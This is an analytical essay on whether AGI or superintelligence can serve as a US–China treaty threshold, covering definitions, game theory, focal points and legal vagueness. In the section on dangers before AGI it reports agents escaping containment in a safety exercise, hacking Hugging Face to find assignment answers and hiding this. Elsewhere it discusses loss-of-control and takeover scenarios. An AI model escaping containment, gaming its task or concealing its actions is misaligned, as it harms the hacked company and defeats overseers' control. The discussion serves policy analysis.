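# AGI as a treaty threshold and the vagueness of its definition

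## AGI, treaty thresholds and focal points

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks, unlike a program that does one thing well, such as playing chess. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Some people propose that rival states, above all the United States and China, promise each other not to build AGI, or at least not to build anything beyond it. But AGI has no agreed definition. If the two countries mean different things by the term, each could build a system that the other considers forbidden and still claim to have kept the treaty.

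### Four families of definition

In ordinary use, the term "AGI" is vague but still meaningful. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, let contributors choose their own definitions, and most chose roughly the same one, a system that does a general range of valuable or important tasks at least as well as a human, with some autonomy. This definition doesn't specify which tasks count, how many the system must do, or which humans it must match.

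More exact definitions differ in what they measure, and for the purposes of a treaty they fall into four families.

Economic definitions of AGI are based on how much valuable work AI can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's founding charter refers to systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level.

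Definitions based on mental performance compare AI with people across the range of human thinking. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the abilities of a well-educated adult and excludes economic value by design.

Some definitions of AGI are based on learning efficiency, or how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to learn a new skill. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed the best-known one in 2019.

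Input definitions are based on what went into making a system, chiefly its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. For example, a rule could treat every model trained with more than a set number of operations as AGI. Sarma and colleagues count such definitions as a supplement to the others, since officials can observe inputs fairly easily, but the same input can produce quite different abilities.

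Definitions of AGI vary even within Google. The company's definition, quoted in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has set the bar at "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", so a system could meet Google's definition and fall well short of his.

Definitions of AGI from different families can measure different things. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts definitions by what each counts as an achievement, and notes that two definitions can both say "human-level" while one measures output on tasks and the other measures speed of learning. Aguilera Briones describes three prominent attempts to define AGI as three different quantities rather than three estimates of one. Better tests would therefore not necessarily make the definitions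 agree. Wording also affects when researchers expect a milestone to be reached. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound similar.

### Thresholds and verification

A threshold is the point at which a treaty's duty or ban begins to apply. It lets governments see what they have given up and when they have grounds to complain about a rival.

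Sarma and colleagues distinguish when an AI capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when people use it widely and when it later changes economies or military power. A ban on building AGI would have to apply at or before the first of these points, when perhaps only the developer knows what it has. A government that waited for visible effects on the labour market would discover a breach long after it happened.

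UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether treaty parties are complying. Verification serves to detect and deter breaches, and it lets honest parties show that they are complying. The handbook gives seismic monitoring of underground nuclear tests as an example of a method that looks for one kind of evidence. Verification has to detect a breach early enough for the other parties to respond, ideally by picking up warning signs before the breach happens. Inspection is also usually reciprocal, so a state that wants to inspect a rival closely must accept equally close inspection at home.

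A treaty threshold can fail because evidence is missing or, even when there is plenty of evidence, because the parties disagree about what it shows. Finke (2026) separates these problems in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* when discussing when states might relax a limit on AI. The condition for relaxing it should be unambiguous, and there must be evidence that all the signatories trust. A seismograph can help establish that a state set off an explosion, but no instrument could establish that a state had built AGI until the parties agreed on what counts as AGI. Finke adds that unambiguous conditions tend to be less accurate, because the things people care about, such as how dangerous a system is, are hard to reduce to a clear test.

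### Why the agreement must enforce itself

Within a country, a court can settle what a contract means and make the losing side pay, but no one can do this between great powers. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, says that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises because they answer to no central authority. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, similarly says that treaties on shared natural resources have to be self-enforcing because no third party can enforce them. Each side keeps such a treaty because breaking it would leave that side worse off.

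Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states agree to hold back from AGI. A year in which both hold back is worth 50 to each, and a year in which both race is worth 20 to each. If only one races, it gets 60 and its rival gets nothing. In any single year, racing is worth more whatever the other state does, which makes this a Prisoners' Dilemma. But if the rival responds to a breach by racing from then on, the state that broke the agreement gains 10 in the first year and loses 30 in every later year. Holding back is then better for any state that values next year at least a quarter as much as this one. If the rival takes four years to react, the state must value each year at least about 71 per cent as much as the year before, which is a lot to ask of a government that believes it is close to a decisive technology.

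So the rival has to notice and be sure enough of what it has noticed to act. The same holds for softer penalties. Finke, who imagines a treaty between the NATO states and China, assumes the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But a state loses reputation for breaking a promise only if others agree that it broke one.

States also have reason to fight beforehand over where to draw the line. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon modelled international agreements as two linked phases, a bargain over terms followed by a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma in which the states carry them out. When states care a lot about the future, agreements are easier to enforce, but each side also has more reason to bargain hard because it will live with the terms for longer. A definition of AGI would be one of those terms,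 and probably the most consequential.

### Focal points

An agreement can also fail when neither side wants to break it, because each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The economist Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) uses a game with these payoffs. His players choose to be friendly or aggressive, relabelled here as "holds back" and "races". The first number in each pair is state A's payoff.

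| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| A races | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

If A expects B to hold back, A does best by holding back too, getting 50 rather than 40. If A expects B to race, A does best by racing, getting 20 rather than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither side gains by changing course alone, but mutual racing is much worse for everyone. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 50*p* to A on average and racing is worth 40*p* + 20(1 − *p*), so A should hold back only if *p* is above two thirds.

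A vague threshold can undermine a treaty even between honest governments. Suppose government A is certain that government B will keep its promise to stop at AGI, but sees at most an even chance that B means the same thing by "AGI" as A does. A then sees at most an even chance that B will stop at A's threshold, so A races.

Something has to make the two sets of expectations converge. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflicts in which the opponents also depend on each other, took up this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked a group of people, many of them students at Yale, where and at what time they would go if they had to meet somebody in New York City. They had not been told where to meet, had no earlier understanding with the other person, and could not communicate. The other person had the same instructions.

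New York has thousands of possible meeting places, so two people guessing at random would almost certainly not match. Yet a majority of Schelling's respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. Each had looked for the place that the other would expect them to choose, which Schelling called a focal point. His sample was small and, in his word, "unscientific", but the effect appeared in most of his puzzles. When asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails.

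Schelling's Yale respondents chose Grand Central because of a habit they shared, as he explained in a 2005 interview with *Region Focus*, a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. In the 1950s, most male students in New England went to men's colleges and most female students to women's colleges, so couples needed a place to meet for dates, and they met at the station clock. Two governments with different languages, laws and AI industries share fewer habits than those students did.

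Unlike the people in the New York puzzle, treaty negotiators can talk to each other, but Schelling thought focal points still mattered. In most negotiations there is a range of outcomes that both sides would accept rather than have no agreement, and each side needs a reason to stop conceding at a particular point in that range. Schelling observed that a bargainer who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can hold there, because no other stopping place is as obvious, while one who retreats to 49 looks likely to keep conceding.

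Schelling's military examples follow the same pattern. Neither side used poison gas in the Second World War, by a largely tacit agreement. Partial rules were possible, such as using gas only against soldiers or only in defence, and some might have been fairer. But allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and under what circumstances, which using none avoided. He argued similarly that because nuclear weapons come in a continuous range of sizes and uses, the only limit that stands out is not to use them at all.

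Schelling's examples suggest that a line needs three things to hold between rivals. Both sides have to notice it, as the students noticed Grand Central. Both have to see the same line, which is hard when there are several similar candidates. When Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to find each other, the eleven who headed for the house all met, while the four who headed for crossroads each picked a different one. Finally, both sides have to be able to tell when somebody has crossed the line. Schelling wanted breaching a limit to be "an overt and dramatic act", because a side that can cross gradually gives its rival no clear moment to respond.

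Schelling held that lasting limits tend to be differences of kind, not degree. This makes it hard to set a lasting limit on anything that grows gradually, as AI mostly does. Numerical limits have the same problem, since one number differs from the next only by degree. However, Schelling was thinking chiefly of limits that enemies find without talking, and a signed treaty can set a number that no one would have guessed. He also noticed that round numbers strongly attract agreement.

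Schelling also saw that a focal point can be attacked. He noted that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious answer can "confuse the issue" by finding several definitions for every term, so that the answer no longer stands out. Several definitions of AGI are already in print, so a government that wanted to evade an AGI threshold would only have to choose among them.

People disagree about whether "AGI" meets the three conditions, which are that both sides notice the line, see it in the same place, and can tell when somebody has crossed it. Those who want to draw the line at human-level AI argue that it is prominent enough, and different enough in kind from what lies below it, for rivals to stop there even without an exact definition. Others would drop the term as too vague to bind anyone, a view similar to that of *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026),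 which finds most definitions of AGI faulty. A third group would instead limit something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. Finke's treaty takes this approach, as does *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence.

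## The case for a line at human-level AI

Most people who want to stop at human-level AI care less about the word "AGI" than about what they expect to happen once such systems exist. The most detailed statement of this position is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI. Aguirre argues that governments should close the "gates" to AI that is at once autonomous, general and highly intelligent, and that companies should build powerful but controllable tools instead.

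### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre objects to the phrase "human-level" for two reasons. People differ enormously in any kind of mental work, so there is no single human level. Intelligence also has many dimensions, so an AI system can be far ahead of people at one task and far behind at another. He therefore breaks AGI into three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling a wide range of tasks and adapting to new ones) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He defines full AGI as having all three at or above the level of top human experts, a standard he admits no individual person meets.

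Aguirre considers AI manageable as long as one of the three properties is missing. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is extremely capable but narrow. A system that answers hard questions in every field but takes no actions is general and capable, but not autonomous. When Aguirre wrote, only humans combined all three properties at a high level. He thinks this combination would let AI replace a person outright instead of speeding up part of a job.

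Aguirre's account of the danger begins with delegation. In his example, a chief executive adopts an AGI adviser because competitors are using them to make faster and better decisions. The advice is consistently good, and following it becomes routine, until the executive's only role is to click "yes, go ahead". The executive has given up control without any machine seizing it. Aguirre then asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. He cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, the principle from the study of control systems that, roughly, a controller needs as many ways to respond as the thing it controls has ways to vary. A person overseeing a much faster and more complex system would have too few.

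Aguirre concedes that AI at about the level of human experts might be manageable, since human experts are. But he doesn't think AI would stay there. AGI would be at least as good as people at AI research, so it could design better versions of itself, and competition between companies and between armies would push its owners to let it. Human-level AI matters in this argument because it is the last point at which people could choose to stop. Aguirre also wants the stop to come before anyone builds the system, because a developer that has spent a fortune building it will be under pressure to use it, and somebody may steal it.

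Aguirre holds that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it, so a government that lost control of AI would also lose control of its country. He applies this to both the United States government and the Chinese Communist Party. In the Prisoners' Dilemma above, a state had reason to cheat on a treaty because it gained by racing alone. If Aguirre is right, a state that raced alone would end up far worse off than under mutual restraint, so it would have no reason to cheat. To hold back, each state would need only enough confidence that the other would too.

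Much therefore depends on whether governments come to believe Aguirre, because one that expects to keep control of its AGI still faces the original temptation. He accepts this and argues that at least the United States and China must each decide independently not to build superintelligence. An agreement, he says, would then assure each that the other was keeping to that decision. He notes that no military has built an army of cloned soldiers, probably because none chose to, and that the record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great".

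Aguirre would enforce a line against superintelligence differently from a line against AGI. He thinks definitions of forbidden development should be as precise as possible, and he would hold off superintelligence by limiting computing power. The total computation behind any AI system's output could not exceed 10^27 operations, about fifty times his estimate for training GPT-4. No system could run faster than 10^20 operations per second. He roughly estimates that OpenAI's o3 needed about that speed to solve a set of abstract puzzles as quickly as a competent person, so the cap would have held a system like o3 to about human speed on those puzzles.

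He concedes that for AGI itself "hard lines and definitions here are more difficult", and that no existing definition would get everyone to agree on whether it exists. He relies mainly on liability. A developer whose system combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm it caused, even if the developer had not been careless, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it came with adequate guarantees of control. Judges could halt work that endangered the public. Later, a regulator would license systems in tiers, with the strictest tier requiring proof of safety before development began.

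The liability rule handles a vague boundary cleverly by making the developer of a borderline system prove that it falls outside the danger zone. But the rule needs a court, and rival states don't share one. The most detailed plan for stopping at AGI therefore uses numerical thresholds for agreements between states and applies the vague standard only within each country.

The three properties are also harder to separate than the plan suggests. Aguirre warns that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that a highly general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He describes his grades of AI as points on continuous spectra, which makes it harder to present AGI as different in kind. Schelling thought lasting limits usually need such a difference.

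### From OpenAI's threshold to a proposed ban

The idea of reserving the strictest rules for AI above a high bar came early from the industry itself. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how companies used the results. Companies could build models below that level without licences or audits. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worried that applying the same standards to much weaker systems would "water down" attention to the dangerous ones.

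They did not want a ban, because they thought that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance and might fail anyway. They described superintelligence as dramatically more capable than even AGI, but did not otherwise say where the threshold should be. In November 2026 the company instead proposed limits set relative to people.

By October 2025, many prominent people had signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the plan also has "strong public buy-in".

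The statement drew an unusually broad coalition. RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) listed among the first signatories the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, two leading Chinese computer scientists at Tsinghua University, also signed. The statement's website has since listed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a separate petition. The institute also published a US poll in which 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence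 until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The institute is a campaigning organisation, and its poll covered only one of the two countries that matter most.

The statement has gaps as treaty language. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement of the same campaign says "most" cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". A system could meet Hardin's description years before it met the other two. The statement also doesn't specify who decides whether either condition for lifting the ban has been met, or whose public has to agree. Under a treaty, one government could announce that its own public had bought in.

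The signatories also differ over what they signed. Russell says the text is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far". Bengio talks about how to advance toward it safely. They could all sign because the text was short, and some might have refused a longer one.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the idea further in September 2026, when they announced a bill in the US Congress called the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their summary defines the banned technology as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. A second definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison,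 and the United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

Despite its name, the bill draws the line close to ordinary definitions of AGI, and its wording greatly affects what the ban would cover. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the definition as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. If matching people is enough, and "people" means average people, the ban might already cover products on sale. In March 2025 Aguirre classed leading language models, such as OpenAI's o1, as weak AGI, which he defined as general systems that perform tasks at about the average human level.

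The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, as Cappelletti notes. Its international part faces a further obstacle because President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) recounts.

### A term that both sides know

Supporters of the line can point out that AGI and superintelligence are already widely known, so negotiators wouldn't have to invent a limit. Aguirre notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all founded with the aim of building AGI. The companies that a treaty would restrain have therefore spent years telling the public that AGI is their goal, which makes a rule against building it easy to understand.

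A well-known line helps only if each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and knows that the other knows this too, which game theorists call common knowledge. The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence said they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The Chinese signatories matter here, and so do events like the meeting on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026, chaired by Sanders, where American and Chinese scholars jointly warned of existential risks from AI (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, 2026). The participants were scholars rather than governments, but they show that people on both sides use the same concepts when they talk to each other about catastrophe.

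This meets Schelling's requirement that both sides notice the line, but does much less to ensure that they see it in the same place. Aguirre himself finds it paradoxical that AGI has become far more important without becoming any better defined, so that experts disagree over whether it is decades away or already here. In Schelling's map puzzle, the players who went to the only house all met, but several different thresholds could be called "AGI".

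A good reply is that two states don't need to stop in exactly the same place. If the United States holds back from building AI that could do most paid work, and China holds back from building AI that matches a well-educated adult, neither has built AGI by its own definition, and the gap between them may not matter much. The trouble starts when one state builds AI that counts as AGI under one definition but not the other. That state can sincerely believe it is keeping its promise while its rival sincerely believes it isn't. The wider the range of AI in dispute, and the faster AI advances through that range, the weaker this reply is.

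Supporters could instead draw the line at superintelligence, which states would accept more easily because they would have less to give up. But Aguirre thinks the step from AGI to superintelligence might be quick, because AI would do much of the research. A government that waited for clear signs of superintelligence in a rival's laboratory would probably see them too late to enforce the line. For this reason, Aguirre backs the higher line with limits on computing power that apply before anyone reaches it.

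### Vague standards in law

Supporters of an AGI line can borrow lawyers' defence of vague terms. Legal theorists distinguish rules, which use fairly precise terms to describe what people may or may not do, from standards, which use terms that somebody has to apply with judgement. *How to Do Things with Standards*, by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, gives the usual examples of a speed limit, which is a rule, and a requirement to drive with reasonable care, which is a standard.

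Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, argues that a standard can guide people, against the objection that it doesn't tell anyone what to do. He uses *State v. Schaeffer*, a 1917 Ohio case about a law against driving faster than was reasonable. He argues that such a law guides drivers by requiring them to work out what speed suits the conditions. A speed that is fine on a clear, empty road isn't fine in fog beside a school, so no single number would be right for both. Shiffrin (2010), in *Inducing Moral Deliberation*, goes further and values some of the vagueness itself, because unclear standards can prompt people to think about what they owe each other.

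The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott has argued that vague law can be better than precise law, partly because precise limits can be arbitrary. A limit on computing power would be arbitrary because a model trained with slightly less than the permitted amount may be more dangerous than a poorly designed one trained with slightly more. A developer who wanted to evade the limit would also know exactly how far it could go. A promise not to build AI that could replace people across the board is harder to get around on a technicality.

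Vagueness may also make people cautious. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the US Supreme Court observed that uncertain laws lead citizens to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than clearly marked boundaries would. The court meant this as a criticism, since cautious people were giving up lawful speech. Supporters of an AGI threshold would welcome the effect, because a state that isn't sure where the line is might stay well short of it, leaving a margin of safety.

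Whether states would stay back from the line depends on what they expect to happen if they cross it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line lies somewhere on a scale of AI progress from 0 to 100, with every point equally likely. Each point of progress is worth 1 to a state, and crossing the line provokes a response that makes it lose 150. Each extra point then adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of crossing, for an expected loss of 1.5, so the state does best to stay at 0. But the rival doesn't know where the line is either. If it responds to only half of real crossings, the expected loss drops to 0.75 a point, less than the point is worth, and the state does best to go all the way to 100. Uncertainty about the line makes a cautious state hold back, but it also makes the rival slower to punish a crossing, and laboratory experiments on uncertain thresholds test which effect is stronger.

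Domestic law has ways of keeping punishment likely. In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, Endicott (1997) accepts that judges often cannot find an answer in a vague law, but concludes that they have a separate duty to settle the dispute anyway. A driver charged with unreasonable speed will therefore get a binding verdict, even if he thinks it is wrong, but nobody has a duty to settle disputes between the United States and China.

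Waldron adds in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* that a word like "reasonable" works badly when officials apply it to people differently from how those people applied it to themselves. Drivers and traffic police use the same roads and have roughly the same idea of reckless driving. Under an AGI treaty, the developer's government would apply the term "AGI" first and its rival second. Each would have a motive to disagree with the other, and the rival would know less about the system.

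The comparison with "reasonable care" also has a more basic flaw. Two people who disagree about reasonable care are usually answering the same question, how careful someone should have been, so further thought might bring them closer together. It might not do the same for two governments whose definitions of AGI measure different things.

States do sign treaties with vague standards, and vagueness doesn't make a treaty worthless. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions on international armed conflicts, for example, requires parties to take "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air to avoid civilian losses. China has joined the protocol; the United States signed it but never ratified it. A government that misjudges a precaution can do better next time, and the treaty survives. But if supporters of an AGI line are right about the danger of crossing it, a government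 that misjudges where AGI begins may not get another chance. A lawyer might distrust a vague AGI ban for that reason alone.

### Signing first and defining later

Diplomats often use ambiguity on purpose. When two governments agree on a phrase but not on its meaning, they sign a text that uses it and settle the meaning later, if at all. This is called constructive ambiguity, a term usually associated with Henry Kissinger.

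The best example for supporters of an AGI line is the ambiguous wording on Taiwan in communiqués between the same two countries. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledges" that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, but does not say it agrees. When the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1979, the English text again used "acknowledges", while the Chinese text used *chengren*, which usually means "recognises". Each government has since relied on its own version. The ambiguity has caused many arguments, but it also allowed the two countries to begin relations that have lasted for decades.

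An AGI treaty could begin in the same way. The two governments would promise not to build AGI and set up a joint commission of experts to work on the definition. Meanwhile, officials would get used to talking to each other and answering questions about their laboratories. If the governments waited for a perfect definition, they might have no treaty while AI continued to advance.

An arms control case is less encouraging. In 1972, as part of the SALT talks, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement limiting their long-range missiles. It barred them from converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but they could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation said in its own statement that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the largest light missile then in service as heavy. The Soviet Union never accepted that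 definition, and it went on to deploy the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced. American critics called this a violation, but without an agreed definition they had little legal basis for the charge.

The two sides finally defined a heavy missile in the SALT II treaty of 1979. They set the limit at the heaviest light missile either side had deployed by the date of signing, the Soviet SS-19, so the definition accommodated the side that had already pushed the limit furthest.

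The ambiguous wording on Taiwan let both governments carry on as before, and neither got steadily closer to a goal by exploiting it. The ambiguous missile wording, by contrast, left room for one side to gain militarily while the talks went on. AGI looks more like the missile case. A state that reads the term loosely can keep building, and by the time a commission has settled the meaning, the state's most advanced systems may comply only under the most permissive definition. The missile definition took seven years to settle, and AI developers are unlikely to wait that long.

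The two sides could still sign first, but something would have to restrain them both while they settle the definition. The Sanders–Casar bill would do this within the United States by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written its rules. Under a treaty with a similar pause, both sides would lose something by delaying, and neither could gain from keeping the definition vague. But the pause would have to apply to something both sides could identify, and "advanced AI" isn't much easier to define than AGI.

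### Dangers that come before AGI

A line at human-level AI does nothing about harm from weaker systems, which can be dangerous without meeting any agreed definition of AGI. An AI system could help someone make a dangerous virus without being able to run a company or do an ordinary office job. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders said that the risks of that year's systems seemed in line with those of other internet technologies. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing.

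Scientists in both countries worry about such dangers too. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that the signatories, who included Chinese and Western researchers, called on states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying safety measures to specific AI abilities, such as shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, without waiting for AGI.

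Aguirre wants to prohibit runaway progress to superintelligence and regulate everything else, including today's systems, through institutions that can handle grey areas. He thinks a system with expert knowledge of virology should face extra scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive, and that governments should restrict the public release of dangerous models, much as they restrict details of nuclear technology. Sanders and Casar also combine a ban with regulation. Their agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, from systems below the ban's threshold.

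Supporters can also argue that a loss of control to AGI would be harder to recover from than harms such as cyberattacks. People patch software after a cyberattack, and they can regulate chemistry tools as they regulate chemicals. Aguirre thinks these risks resemble those of other powerful technologies, but that a loss of control to AGI might be permanent. If he is right, it makes sense to put the strictest commitment where a mistake would be hardest to undo, even though other harms will come first.

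As a reply to the charge that an AGI line is useless, I find this convincing.

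## The case that the term is too vague to bind rivals

Tying a treaty's strictest commitment to AGI helps only if a state that reaches AGI has to stop. Critics of the term doubt that any state would ever have to, because a government could always say that its AI had not quite reached AGI, and its rival could not prove otherwise.

### How a bound state can deny crossing

AI improves by degrees, so no single event marks the arrival of AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Manhattan Project scientists would know whether they had succeeded, because the bomb would either explode or not. Narayanan and Kapoor think no level of AI ability has that kind of significance, so there is no equivalent event to observe.

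Soon after OpenAI released its model o3, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. Others saw marginal improvement at best. Anyone could try o3, so secrecy did not cause the disagreement. Aguilera Briones describes a similar dispute in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

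Definitions of AGI put its beginning at different points along this gradual climb. Even a single definition leaves a lot of room, because testers must choose which humans to compare the system with, which tasks to include and, as Aguilera Briones notes, the conditions of access and effort. A government that wanted its own system to fall short could compare it with specialists, include tasks that require remembering last month's work, and test it without its usual software tools. A rival could compare the same system with ordinary people, set written questions and allow every available tool.

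Each state then has a motive to read the term narrowly for itself and broadly for its rival. It can do so without lying, because its government hears from its own developers about their system's mistakes but probably learns about the rival's system from its most impressive results. Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described "essentially contested concepts", terms that mix description with praise or blame so thoroughly that competent speakers never settle how to apply them. Users of such a term know that others contest it, and they exploit the disagreement. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether "AGI" meets all of Gallie's conditions.

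A ban would also change companies' incentives to call a system AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companies now have enormous incentives to declare that some near-future system is AGI, since investors and customers expect it. Under a ban, the same announcement would amount to admitting a violation. A company that has spent years promising AGI could then argue, quite plausibly, that its latest model falls short.

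### Two ways the agreement fails

In one kind of failure, both sides build systems that count as AGI under several definitions, and each insists on a definition that its own system doesn't meet. Neither accuses the other, because any definition broad enough to cover the rival's system would also cover its own. The treaty remains in force but restrains neither side. This could be worse than having no treaty if voters and other governments relax because they believe the race has stopped.

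The opposite failure is a false accusation. One state stays below the threshold as it honestly understands it, but its rival applies a broader definition, concludes that the state has cheated, and starts racing. The rival doesn't need to be certain, because in the second of the two games above, a state holds back only while it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that the other is holding back too. One ambiguous system could therefore be enough to end the agreement.

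A government that wanted to leave an AGI treaty could use the ambiguity as a pretext. Finke notes that some arms treaties let a state withdraw if it discloses the extraordinary events behind its decision, and that other parties have disputed whether a withdrawal was legitimate. The United Nations, for example, does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state leaving an AGI treaty could always cite a rival's newest model as the extraordinary event. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI treaty, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken. A wrongly accused state would have those four months to show that its system was not AGI, which would be no easier than proving the accusation.

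If the parties were quicker to punish each other over suspicious systems, fewer violations would go unpunished, but more compliant parties would be punished. Critics conclude that only a clearer threshold could reduce both errors.

### A worked example

The argument so far shows that a vague threshold is easy to dispute, but not that a disputed threshold has no effect. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how a threshold can be easy to dispute and still have an effect.

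Suppose that AI capability runs along a scale from 0 to 100 and that people use three definitions of AGI, with thresholds at 50, 70 and 90. The range from 50 to 90 is the disputed zone, where a system meets some definitions but not others. Suppose also that the chance that the rival recognises and punishes a crossing equals the share of definitions the system meets. That chance is one third at 50, two thirds at 70, and one at 90.

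At each of these points, the state gains 10 by continuing. If the rival punishes it, the agreement breaks down and the state loses *c*. The state therefore stops at the first point where the chance of punishment times *c* is more than 10.

| Cost of breakdown (*c*) | Expected loss at 50 | Expected loss at 70 | Expected loss at 90 | Where the state stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 40 | 50 |
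| 20 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20 | 70 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 90 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8 | nowhere |

If the line were clearly set at 70, and the rival punished every crossing and nothing else, it would hold whenever *c* was above 10. The vague line holds at 50 if the state would lose a great deal from breakdown, at 70 if it would lose a fair amount, and at 90 if it would lose only slightly more than it gains by going on. Vagueness therefore moves the effective line, sometimes making it stricter than a clear one. The line disappears only in the bottom row, where a clear line would also fail because the state loses less from certain punishment than it gains by going on.

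Vagueness is still a problem where the limit restrains both sides. When *c* is 20, the state knowingly goes past 50 and accepts a one-in-three chance that the agreement ends there. A treaty that in theory stops both sides at 70 would often collapse before either got that far.

Much depends, then, on how bad governments expect a breakdown to be. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about the race to superintelligence, treats a breakdown as very harmful, as Aguirre does, and suggests that once political leaders shared an understanding of the danger, the fear of conflict might be "enforcement enough". Leaders who believed this would be in the top row, and even a badly defined line would restrain them. A breakdown would do less harm if states mainly risked their reputations, as Finke assumes.

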